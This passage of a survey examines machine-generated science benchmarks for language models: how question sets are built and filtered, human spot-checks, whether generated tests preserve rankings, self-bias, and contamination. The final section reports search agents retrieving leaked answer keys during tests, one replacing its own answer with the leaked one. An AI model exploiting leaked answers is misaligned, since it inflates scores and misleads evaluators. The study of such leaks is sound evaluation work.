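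This produced 227,430 question-answer pairs, and the team filtered the test and training sets differently. For the test set, GPT-4 scored the pairs from 1,200 papers on relevance, independence from the paper, completeness, accuracy and internal logic. The team dropped any pair that scored below 3 out of 5 on any criterion, leaving about 71%. For the training set, a program deleted every pair that contained "this paper" or "this study". That removed about one pair in six, even though the generator had been instructed not to refer to the paper. Of the final 188,042 pairs, only the 8,531 in the test set had passed GPT-4's scoring.

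The reference answer in this method is whatever the model took from the paper, and "accuracy" means agreement with the paper. Wan and colleagues found that 99.15% of the numbers in the answers also appear in the source, so the model rarely invents numbers. It could still attach a real number to the wrong quantity.

The paper may also be wrong. Suppose it reports that a new material stays stable for 1,000 hours, and later experiments show that it breaks down after 100. The stored answer is still 1,000 hours, so a model that answers 100 hours gets no credit. Wan and colleagues chose highly cited papers, which may help a little, but neither their process nor the two described next includes a search for later findings.

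Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CS-54K*, used a more elaborate process on 14,474 AI papers:

1. Software converts each paper to text and splits it into passages.
2. A model expands a general request, such as one for questions about the experimental settings, into several drafts.
3. A search finds passages relevant to each draft, and the model uses them to write a specific question.
4. The model answers the question using only retrieved passages.

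This gave about 600,000 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 then judged whether each answer was reasonable, seeing only the question and the answer, which left about 100,000 pairs. Three other models answered the remaining questions. DeepSeek-R1 removed a pair if all three answers were unrelated to the reference answer, or if all three were vague or nonsensical. That left 54,076 pairs, about 9% of the original set.

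The last filter is roughly the reverse of selection against models. It removes questions that are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, but also sound questions that are too hard for all three models. This probably makes the test cleaner but easier.

The instructions also forbid phrases such as "this research" so that the questions make sense on their own. But a question can make sense on its own and still need the source text. One question asks what hardware the researchers used for work on a benchmark called INCLUDE-BASE, and the answer is a single Nvidia A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. In the main test, models answer without the paper and can't work out this answer by reasoning, so they have to remember the paper or guess. OpenAI's o3 got it right and GPT-5 failed to answer, but this is weak evidence of which model is better at science.

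Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, avoid this problem by giving the tested model the paper. Their 6,211 questions are about what 494 papers say, so a question can depend on the text, and an answer remains correct even if the paper is later refuted. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the questions. For each one, it had to fill in a form with the expected answer and exact supporting quotes, from at least two sections if the question combines information. Some questions contain a false premise, such as a placebo group in a study that had none, and the tested model should point this out.

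A program can check that a quote is in the paper, but not that it supports the answer. Imran and Solanky budgeted for graduate students to check the questions, then skipped this because of the cost. They acknowledge that "no stratified subset has been independently validated", meaning that nobody outside the team has checked a sample drawn from each category. The share of wrong reference answers is therefore unknown.

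They found one serious fault during development. The false-premise questions listed too few acceptable quotes, often one or none, so models got no credit for citing other relevant passages. When the program began accepting any genuine quote from the paper, scores on these questions rose by about 65 percentage points, although the models' behavior hadn't changed.

### Questions made from templates

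*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents SDABench, a set of 6,527 questions about analyzing data. The researchers started from questions in existing benchmarks, such as "Is there a significant correlation between soil moisture and stomatal conductance?" Stomatal conductance is how easily gases pass through a leaf's pores.

Language models in four roles process each of these seed questions. The first identifies the question's scientific field, the type of analysis and the data columns it needs. The second replaces the specifics with typed blanks, producing a template such as "Is there a significant correlation between {variable_1} and {variable_2}?", and records what may go in each blank. The third fills the blanks from a dataset. The fourth rejects questions that are illogical, don't fit the data, reveal their answer or nearly duplicate another question.

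A program written for the template then computes the reference answer. Suppose the third model fills the blanks with soil moisture and stomatal conductance again, and the dataset contains these made-up measurements from six plants:

| Plant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture $x$ (%) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Stomatal conductance $y$ (mmol/m²/s) | 80 | 120 | 110 | 170 | 160 | 200 |

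The averages are 22.5 and 140. The usual (Pearson) correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum(y_i-\bar y)^2}}=\frac{1950}{\sqrt{437.5\times 9800}}\approx 0.94$$

To test whether chance could explain this, the program computes

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}\approx 5.6$$

With six plants, a value above 2.78 is significant at the 5% level, so the program stores "yes". The same code can test temperature and reaction rate in a chemistry dataset.

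No model has to supply the answer, and anyone can rerun the calculation. But the template doesn't specify which measure of correlation or which significance level to use. A correlation based on ranks gives 0.89 for the same plants. Both correlations are significant at the 5% level, but only the first is significant at 1%. Unless the full question specifies both the measure and the level, the template has the same kind of fault as the Kitaev problem.

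A mistake in a template affects every question made from it, about 20 on average, but reviewers can fix them all at once by correcting the template. Shi and colleagues first removed 779 candidates with problems such as underspecified variables or ambiguous wording. After manually checking all 307 templates, the programs behind them and 2,000 questions, they corrected 11 minor problems and dropped another 324 questions. If most of those 324 came from the sample of 2,000, many similar cases may remain among the questions that nobody read.

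Most of SDABench's data are generated too. GPT-4o proposed scientific scenarios and the equations that link their variables, and a program produced 50 datasets with added noise. A separate part, SDA-Real, uses real data, but its 527 questions come from the same template process.

Questions from one template resemble each other. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 5% on the written questions before training and 53% after training on other questions from the collection. GPT-5.4 scored 58% without such training. Llama may have improved partly by learning the required answer format, but it probably also learned the patterns that the questions share.

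### Questions selected from existing sets

*SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assembles a test on any requested topic from about two million existing questions with answers. It organizes the questions with an *ontology*, a catalog of concepts that records which ones are special cases of others. The team selected 641 concepts, each about as broad as a textbook chapter, to use as labels, and added another label for non-scientific questions. A small model trained for this task labels every question.

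When a user asks for a test of, for example, technical chemistry, three large models rank the labels by relevance, and the system keeps the top ten. It then lists every question with at least one of these labels, starting with those that match the most. Running the models on the whole list would cost too much, so the system finds a cutoff by *binary search*. The three models vote on whether the question in the middle is relevant. If most vote yes, the search continues in the lower half of the list, and otherwise in the upper half. Even a list of all two million questions would need only about 21 votes.

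Finally, the system chooses at most 100 questions whose difficulty and readability resemble those of the whole selection. A model writes wrong options for them, so the finished test is multiple choice even when the original questions were not.

The search relies on relevance falling steadily down the list, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. If the first question it checks is off-topic, the search discards the lower half of the list, including any relevant questions there. Off-topic questions can also remain above the cutoff. Three master's students reviewed 50 chemistry questions and gave them average scores of 92% for correctness but only 70% for relevance.

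The reference answers come from the original collections, which include GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They are not rechecked, so any errors in those collections can end up in the new test.

Another risk is choosing trivial questions, because the most obviously relevant ones are often the easiest. When Gu and colleagues took the first 100 questions that the models judged relevant, the resulting model rankings agreed less with those from expert-written tests. They suspect that these questions test textbook facts that nearly every model gets right.

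*Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (2026) describes a way to generate questions directly from an ontology. A program turns formal definitions into multiple-choice questions, and logic software proves that each wrong option is wrong. This produced 112 questions from a teaching ontology about pizza and 15,216 from an ontology of diseases, with no manual work on individual questions. The answers follow from the definitions, but a model that has memorized a public ontology may be able to answer without reasoning.

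### Leaked answers and near-duplicates

A question's wording can give away its answer, as in "Does the stone land at 19.8 m/s, as conservation of energy requires?" Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *MSQA* when they used GPT-4o to turn long answers about materials science into yes-or-no questions. The drafts often contained revealing details, and too many of the answers were "yes". The team then set the answers in advance, 878 true and 879 false, and told GPT-4o to leave out unnecessary detail and use approximate values where precision didn't matter.

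In their long answers, models used phrases such as "the K0 Samples", which mean nothing to someone who hasn't read the source paper. When Cheung and colleagues told the models to avoid the word "the", the answers began to name the actual substances. Deleting phrases such as "this study" would not have fixed the problem.

In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions to match US school standards. A program rejected near-duplicates, meaning any draft that scored at least 88 out of 100 for textual similarity to another. This filter and checks on reading level and suitability together rejected 4,433 middle-school drafts and 1,770 high-school drafts, which the model replaced.

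Such a filter would mishandle an example from Wan and colleagues, which pairs a question about the advantages of using zeolites (porous minerals) with one about the disadvantages. The two would score about 97, so the program would delete one, although their answers are completely different. It could also keep two questions that have the same meaning but different wording.

Wan and colleagues instead had a model rate how similar pairs of questions were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 2,250 pairs, each drawn from a single paper, only about 2% scored above 0.7. But they didn't compare questions from different papers, and doing so for the whole set would take nearly 18 billion comparisons.

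### How much do people check?

In 2025, *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* warned that language models could not yet reliably validate the questions they generate. Newer models are better at this, but human checks are still the main evidence of how many faults get past the automatic filters. The amount of checking varies a lot:

| Set | Questions | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
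| SciQAG | 188,042 | 100 pairs | Used to compare GPT-4's scores with experts' |
| CS-54K | 54,076 | 160 pairs | 92.2% passed |
| ResearchQA | 6,211 | Individual questions, informally | No error rate |
| SDABench | 6,527 | 307 templates and 2,000 questions | 11 problems corrected, 324 questions dropped |
| MSQA | 1,757 long-answer | Questions left after filtering, and 50 answers | 92.9% of answers passed |

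If CS-54K's pass rate holds for the 4,050 questions that Wang, Zhou and colleagues set aside as a test, about 300 of them are faulty. The rate varies by question type. Every sampled question about previous methods passed, but only 82.5% of the judgments on questions about experimental results were favorable. The reviewers checked the answers against the source papers, so they would have passed an answer that matched its paper even if later work had overturned the finding.

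Questions that models agree on still need human review. Schroeder and colleagues had three models vote on every question in their school-science set and dropped the 89 that the models disagreed on. A former science teacher then reviewed the questions and found that some still didn't properly match the standards.

None of these teams reports how long its human review took, but a rough calculation shows why they rely on samples. At five minutes per question-answer pair, one person would need nearly eight years of full-time work to check all of SciQAG. At an hour per template, checking SDABench's 307 templates would take about two months. Even a sound template can produce a silly question, though, when a model fills the blanks with two variables that no scientist would compare.

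## Do machine-generated questions measure the same thing as human-written ones?

Even if reviewers removed every faulty question from a generated test, it might still give different results from a test that experts wrote. A generated copy of a test can preserve the *validity* of the questions (they are clear, on topic and correctly answered), their difficulty, and the ranking of the models that take it. Preserving one of these doesn't guarantee the others, as in this made-up example:

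| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written original, no faults | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Copy 1: all valid, but easier | 92% | 88% | 84% |
| Copy 2: all valid, equally hard on average | 55% | 58% | 67% |
| Copy 3: a fifth of the reference answers wrong | 56% | 48% | 40% |

Copy 3 ranks the models correctly despite its faults, because its wrong reference answers lower every model's score by the same proportion. Copy 2 has no faults but ranks the models in reverse order, perhaps because it tests recall where the original tested calculation. Someone could use copy 3 to choose between models, but to decide whether a model is good enough for a job, they would also need the difficulty to be right.

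Researchers often measure agreement between rankings with *Spearman's rank correlation*. If $d$ is the difference between a model's positions on two tests and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Copies 1 and 3 score 1 against the original, and copy 2 scores −1.

### Two rebuilt reading tests

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had GPT-4 Turbo rebuild two tests about Wikipedia passages. DROP asks questions that require counting, comparing or arithmetic. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one example, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still use the guitar. The same question is also asked about three edited versions of the passage. One rewords the negation, one removes it, and one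 changes what it applies to, so that the fire destroys the guitar too. The four passages form a bundle, which a model solves only if it answers correctly for all of them.

The study separates validity from difficulty unusually well, although its tests, CondaQA and DROP, aren't science tests. One of the researchers checked a sample of generated questions and judged 73% valid for CondaQA and 89% for DROP. Sixteen language researchers then compared generated questions with human-written ones and found the human-written ones no more valid. For CondaQA, they accepted 58% of the human-written questions and 65% of the generated ones.

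For the test of difficulty, the team kept only generated items that were valid and that at least two of three people answered the same way. These are the results for whole bundles on CondaQA, and for word overlap with the reference answer on DROP:

| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2% | 36.4% | 50.5% | 74.6% |
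| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% | 59.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5% | 38.6% | 57.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% | 61.7% | 84.8% |

Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version of DROP than on the human-written one, but the models ranked in the same order on both. Scores on the generated version of CondaQA were only about 2 points higher on average, yet Llama fell from first place to last, and the rank correlation between the two versions is about −0.36.

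Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. The CondaQA ranking is weak evidence for this. The percentages correspond to 43 original bundles and 44 generated ones, so chance alone could plausibly explain Llama's 15-point fall. The difference in difficulty on DROP is more convincing, but it may be partly because the team removed ambiguous questions from the generated set and seems to have used the originals as they were. Any ambiguous originals would lower scores on the human-written version and make the generated one look easier.

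### Copies that kept the ranking

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, got a more favorable result. They took passages from 12 existing question sets and had models write new questions about them. Thirteen models then answered both the new questions and the human-written ones without seeing the passages. When the generated test mixed questions written by five models, the 13 models' rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.91, and their accuracies had a correlation of 0.74.

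Those figures are for multiple-choice questions. When the models had to write their answers, the accuracy correlation hardly changed, at 0.72, but the rank correlation fell to 0.61. This drop matters a lot for open-ended tests, although Majurski and Matuszek say that none of their findings depend on the format. The rank correlation for written answers also depended on which model wrote the questions, ranging from 0.42 with Llama 3.2 3B to 0.85 with Gemma 3 27B.

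Two features of the study made agreement easier. The tested models ranged from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and almost any reasonable test can distinguish such different models. The human-written test was also partly machine-made, because Llama 4 Maverick had reworded most of its questions and written wrong answer options for them.

Majurski and Matuszek's closest test to science used textbooks in six subjects, including physics, chemistry and biology, to imitate part of MMLU-Pro. The rank correlation was 0.83. They checked 120 of the generated questions and found 111 entirely correct. One they rejected had a reference answer saying that chromium oxide protects stainless steel, while the textbook mentions only "an oxide layer". The answer was chemically correct, because the protective layer is chromium oxide, but the question was about what the text says.

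*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) copied seven MMLU subjects using a few Wikipedia pages for each, at under $2 per subject. The copies were harder than the originals, and the models' average scores on the two had a rank correlation of 1. However, the paper describes eight models and reports only seven data points for this correlation, so it is somewhat unclear what went into it. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30. The copies may therefore be good for ranking models overall but much less good for finding the best model in a single subject, such as astronomy.

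The greater difficulty of the MMLU copies isn't necessarily an improvement, because some of it may come from faulty questions that no model could get right. In a separate check of 2,000 questions from other documents, human reviewers judged about 85% of YourBench's questions valid, and the MMLU copies may have a similar share of faults.

### Why the studies disagree

The favorable studies mostly tested factual recall, used multiple choice and compared models of very different strength. Gill and colleagues tested careful reading with five fairly capable models. They also scored whole bundles, so a model could lose all the credit for a question by making a single mistake.

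A generated test may also agree with a human-written one when comparing some parts of a system but not others. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied systems that look up documents before a language model writes the answer. Questions written by GPT-4o ranked different search settings in roughly the same order as human questions did. When the team compared different language models using the same search settings, the two rankings often disagreed and were sometimes close to reversed. The human questions tended to be vague, while the generated ones were specific, such as which award an actor won at a particular festival. Many of the scores measured only similarity to a reference answer, so some of the disagreement may come from the models' writing styles.

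How well machine-generated questions preserve model rankings also depends on the subject. It varied sharply across the four areas in *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), where models wrote 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Physics wasn't included. Models that wrote more faulty questions also tended to write questions with lower *discrimination*, meaning the questions were worse at separating strong models from weak ones. The correlation was −0.62, but it is based on only six question-writing models.

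Model rankings seem to carry over from machine-generated questions to human-written ones better than scores do. In library cataloging, *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) found that model rankings on machine-written documents also carried over to natural text more reliably than accuracy did.

Results from exams for medical students and doctors are also mixed. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, 24 junior doctors got 78% of the AI-written questions right and 69% of the human-written ones. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* reports no significant difference in difficulty across 24 pairs of questions on the same topics. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 students were tested, and the AI-written questions were worse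 at separating stronger students from weaker ones, with a discrimination of 0.19 compared with 0.29. These results may not apply to open-ended questions for language models, because the exams were multiple choice and a question that is hard for a student may be easy for a model.

### Does a model do better on its own questions?

A generated test could also favor the model that wrote it. On CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions, and all three OpenAI models did better on them than on the originals, while Llama and Qwen did worse. This could be chance, since there were so few bundles, and on DROP every model did better on the new questions.

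Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured the effect directly with seven models. They allowed for differences in difficulty by dividing a model's accuracy $a$ by the average accuracy $\bar a$ of all the models on the same test. The model's self-bias is

$$\frac{a_{\text{own}}}{\bar a_{\text{own}}}-\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{\bar a_{\text{human}}}$$

Suppose the average model scores 60% on both tests. A model that scores 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-written one has a self-bias of 0.10. The average self-bias in the study was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

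Yuan and colleagues varied one thing at a time to find the cause. They had each model reword human-written questions, write new questions for another model to answer, or supply the reference answers to human-written questions. The reference answers accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, while topic and style had much smaller effects. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its wrong answers often match the faulty reference answers it supplied.

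If this is right, the advantage should mostly disappear when the reference answers don't depend on the model's own judgment. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) fits this prediction. Its answers come from structured data about imaginary patients, and a language model only writes the patients' charts. When GPT 5.3 rewrote some of the charts that a Kimi model had written, the ranking stayed essentially the same, and GPT did slightly worse on its own charts. *DevBench* (2026), a test of code writing with human review, also found no significant advantage for models from the same company as the question writer. Rankings from three different question writers correlated at 0.91 or higher.

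Zheng, Luo and colleagues found that some models did worse on their own family's questions than on the others. In computer science, the difference ranged from 2.6 points better for GPT models to 9.1 points worse for Claude. The researchers suggest that a family may write harder questions. But the whole panel scored only about 3 points lower on Claude's questions than on the others, so difficulty probably explains just part of Claude's deficit.

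The bias is larger when the same model also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write translation tests, mostly from languages with little training data. When each model also graded the translations, it ranked itself first. Claude Opus 4 ranked itself about half a position higher than the other two models ranked it. When it wrote the test but an independent program graded the translations, the difference was a tenth of a position. Test makers can avoid the added bias by using different models to write and grade. Mixing questions from several models also helps, and having the models check each other's reference answers helps more. With these and other corrections, Yuan and colleagues raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

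### Research-level science

No study yet seems to have compared expert-written free-response science questions with generated ones on the same research-level material. The closest substitutes are studies in which models rate the questions. In *CHIMERA* (2026), o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared problems from Humanity's Last Exam with mathematics and physics problems that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had written. Both judges preferred the generated problems for their clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning. For *SPM-Bench* (2026), a generated set on scanning probe microscopy, four models rated 200 sampled questions 4.08 out of 5 on average.

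High ratings from models are weak evidence of quality. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), model judges also rated generated questions slightly above real, carefully vetted questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. The researchers suspect that the judges preferred the style of the generated questions. Gill and colleagues' results are another reason for doubt, because people liked the generated questions even though they were easier. Auditors have also found so many faults in Humanity's Last Exam that a set of problems can be clearer than that benchmark and still not be very good.

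A good comparison would have experts and models write questions from the same papers, have other experts check both sets without knowing who wrote them, and test many models of similar strength on both. It should also split the expert questions in half and compare the model rankings from the two halves. If those rankings have a correlation of only 0.8, we shouldn't expect rankings from machine-generated questions to agree more closely with the expert ones.

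### Human authors have weaknesses too

The studies above treat human-written questions as the standard, but Ansari and colleagues found defects in more than half of CMT-Benchmark's expert-written questions, a far higher share than Majurski and Matuszek found among their generated ones. A generated test can therefore disagree with a human-written one because the human-written one is wrong. The difference in defect rates doesn't show that models write better questions, because the generated questions tested textbook facts, which are much easier to get right than CMT-Benchmark's research calculations.

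Expert tests are also small and often narrow. For *Deep Research in Physical Sciences* (2026), experts wrote questions, reviewed each other's work, settled disagreements and checked for leaked answers. This produced 200 questions, mostly about condensed matter physics, organic synthesis and catalysis. A test's topics depend on who contributes, because contributors tend to write about what they know, as TheoPhysEval's physicists did.

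Experts have their own conventions too, such as the two ways of writing spins in the Kitaev problem. Bommarito cites a study of library catalogs in which different agencies nearly always agreed on at least one subject heading for a book, but chose identical sets only 39% of the time. A test that uses one cataloger's choices as the reference answers partly measures whether a model shares that cataloger's habits.

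Generating questions is cheap compared with checking them. Gill and colleagues paid people $1,744 to answer generated questions and edits, far more than it cost to generate YourBench's copies of MMLU. Still, a generated test can be much larger than an expert-written one for the same money. Suppose a tester wants to know how accurately a model would answer all the questions that experts in a field might ask, and the true figure is 60%. With 50 expert questions, the standard error is about 7 points. With 5,000 generated questions, it is about 0.7 points, but using generated questions may also bias the estimate. The larger test gives the better estimate unless that bias exceeds about 7 points, as it would if the generated questions were easier than the expert ones by as much as the generated version of DROP was easier than the original.

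Bias distorts a comparison between two models only if it affects them differently. The average self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found in mathematics amounts to about 6 points when the average score is 60%, enough to reverse many leaderboard rankings. A tester could check for such a bias by giving the same models a small set of expert-written questions, but 50 questions would reveal only a large bias.

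## How does earlier exposure to questions or answers inflate scores?

A small set of expert-written questions can check a machine-generated test only if the models haven't seen those questions. Many such questions have been online for years. A model that has seen them can answer from memory, so its score overstates how well it would do on new ones.

Exposure can happen in four ways:

| What the model has seen | Example with the falling stone |
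|---|---|
| The question, in training | The training data include a website with the stone question and "19.8 m/s" |
| The source of the question, in training | The training data include a textbook chapter on falling objects |
| Training material from another model that had seen the question | The other model writes practice problems, and one is almost the stone question |
| The answer, during the test | The model searches the web and finds the test with its answers |

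Whether exposure invalidates a score depends on what the score should measure. Learning from a textbook chapter on the topic is legitimate, because scientists do the same and the knowledge helps with other questions. But if a question asks for a derivation and the source paper states the result, a model trained on that paper may recall the result instead of deriving it. Training on the question itself invalidates even a test of pure knowledge, because the test questions are a sample of what people might ask, and a model that has studied them scores higher than it would on other questions.

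Practice problems from another model are fine if they teach the physics without reproducing the test. Similarly, an agent that finds a relevant paper during a test is doing what a researcher would do, but a researcher couldn't find an answer key, because real research questions don't have one.

### Searching the training data for copies

Developers usually search their training data for runs of text that also appear in a test. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for 13 matching words in a row, and the one for GPT-4 looked for 50 matching characters. Both would miss "A pebble drops from a 20 m tower; find its speed at the ground" in the training data, although a model that learned to solve it could also solve the stone question.

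Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such reworded copies *semantic duplicates* in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched for them in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. Software found the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. The team found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test. Olmo's developers had missed these copies and have since dealt with them.

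"Contamination" is a strong word for some of this, such as the MBPP task of flattening a nested list, which many programming courses cover. The training experiments are more worrying. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, which the model had never seen. A related test showed no improvement, though the model scored close to chance on it. Even when reworded items made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the team estimates for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points.

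### Testing the model's memory

Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but they can hide part of a question and ask the model to complete it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes such a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with written answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of more than half the questions when given the first 60% of each. When given 80%, it answered 63.8% of them correctly without seeing the rest. The continuation of a long problem is hard to guess, so this is strong evidence of exposure.

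A wrong reference answer can also reveal exposure. The stored answer to the question about the four stars is $-\sqrt2$, but the ratio can't be negative, so a model that gives this answer has probably seen it before.

A model that fails a memory test may still have seen the text, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that later reinforcement learning hides most of the signs that detectors rely on but leaves much of the score inflation. The simplest check is to ask a model what it knows. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper on a system that proposes research ideas, asked five models about ten recent papers, and no model recognized any of them. But a model that knew a quarter of all such papers would recognize none of ten random ones about 6% of the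 time.

### Three methods on MMLU

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) studied the multiple-choice test MMLU by checking for text overlap, rewording questions and hiding parts of them. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

To check for text overlap, researchers searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each of 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact correct answer. The 13.8% of questions they flagged are online, but this doesn't show that any developer trained on them.

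They then estimated how much exposure had raised the models' accuracy:

$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy}\times\text{flagged share}\times 0.4$$

For science and engineering this gives $0.74\times0.181\times0.4$, or 0.054, and for the humanities 0.030. These are the ends of the reported range, an estimated gain of 3 to 5.4 percentage points. The gain is not a measured difference, because the formula in effect assumes that exposure accounts for 40% of models' correct answers on flagged questions. An older study, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), reports that contamination clearly raised accuracy on two other tests but had little effect on MMLU.

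For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions so that they described their subjects indirectly instead of naming them. The six models' average accuracy fell by 7.0 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. The breakdown by subject gives a fall of 11.5 points, although the two averages should nearly agree. Indirect wording can also make a question harder to understand, and GPT-4o may have spoiled some of the questions when rewriting them. GPT-4o was the only model that didn't do worse on the indirect versions. Accuracy fell the most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, but their broader categories had below-average shares of flagged questions. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing, which suggests a problem with how its answers were read.

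The hidden-part test hid either a wrong option or a single long word from each question. It flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, but it was too easy to pass. In the stone question, the hidden word would be "resistance", which anyone could guess from "Ignore air ...".

Reddy M and Karmakar show that many MMLU questions are easy to find online and that most of the models are sensitive to wording. It remains unclear how far exposure inflates the scores.

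### Before and after the training cut-off

Developers often announce a *training cut-off*, the date when a model's training data end. If the model does better on questions from before that date than on later ones, it may have seen the earlier ones.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that whether models do worse on papers published after their training cut-offs depends on how the questions are made. They had o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cut-offs. The team then blanked out key terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and had three of the models fill them in. All three did worse on the later papers, by 0.7 to 2.3 points according to a model grader. With an older set of papers and models, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3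 points.

The models had probably seen many of the earlier papers, but this seems to have helped only when a question kept the paper's wording. Zhang, Dev and colleagues warn that contamination is possible even when scores don't drop. Still, having seen a paper apparently gives little advantage on a question that requires working something out, which may be good news for test makers. However, if newer papers produced easier questions, that could hide a real advantage.

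There is little evidence from longer scientific tasks. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, reports no consistent advantage for findings from before the cut-off, but it has only 40 tasks. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) used 300 written-answer questions from public US olympiads held between 2017 and 2026. They can't rule out contamination and consider scores by year only a rough check, because the problems also change from year to year.

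### A comparison with private problems

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, had a better comparison. They used reinforcement learning to train a small DeepSeek model on about 1,000 problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about quantum field theory, the framework behind particle physics. They then tested the model on new synthetic problems and on three outside sets:

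| Test set | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic problems like those in training | 39.4% | 54.1% | 14.7 |
| Problems adapted from textbooks and courses | 8.8% | 14.4% | 5.6 |
| Problems adapted from physics papers | 19.1% | 25.0% | 5.9 |
| TPBench, private and human-written | 25.7% | 31.4% | 5.7 |

The textbooks and papers are public, so the small model's original training data may have included them. Gemini's may have too, and Gemini may have reproduced parts of them in the practice problems. TPBench's problems are private, which rules out both kinds of exposure. Scores rose by about the same amount on TPBench as on the two adapted sets. If the training had worked mainly by helping the small model recall public problems or by showing it parts of them, scores should have risen more on the adapted sets.

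The team also trained the model to imitate stronger models' solutions. Scores then rose more on TPBench (3.3 points) than on the two adapted sets (1.3 and 0.4), which also suggests that contamination isn't the main cause of the improvement. Scores on synthetic problems rose much more, probably because those problems resemble the training problems, as with SDABench's templates.

The comparison provides little evidence about whether the scores themselves are inflated, because exposure could have raised the adapted sets' scores equally before and after training. TPBench is also small, and the reported uncertainties cover only variation between attempts, not the choice of problems. The gains differ relative to the starting scores, with the textbook score rising by nearly two thirds and the TPBench score by less than a quarter.

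### Finding the answers online

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3.4% of the questions, the search results included a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. In one case, the agent replaced its own answer with the one it found. When the team blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points. That is only about half a point on the whole test, but it is enough to matter when two models are nearly tied. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved pages from the site.

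Leaks are more common in medicine, where exam-preparation sites copy questions freely. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical question sets, mostly with Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent. They distinguish search results that point to a test, pages that contain the question or its context, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. Only pages with the answer consistently helped. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, 8% of the agent's provisional answers were correct just before it found a page with the answer, and 90% were correct one step later.

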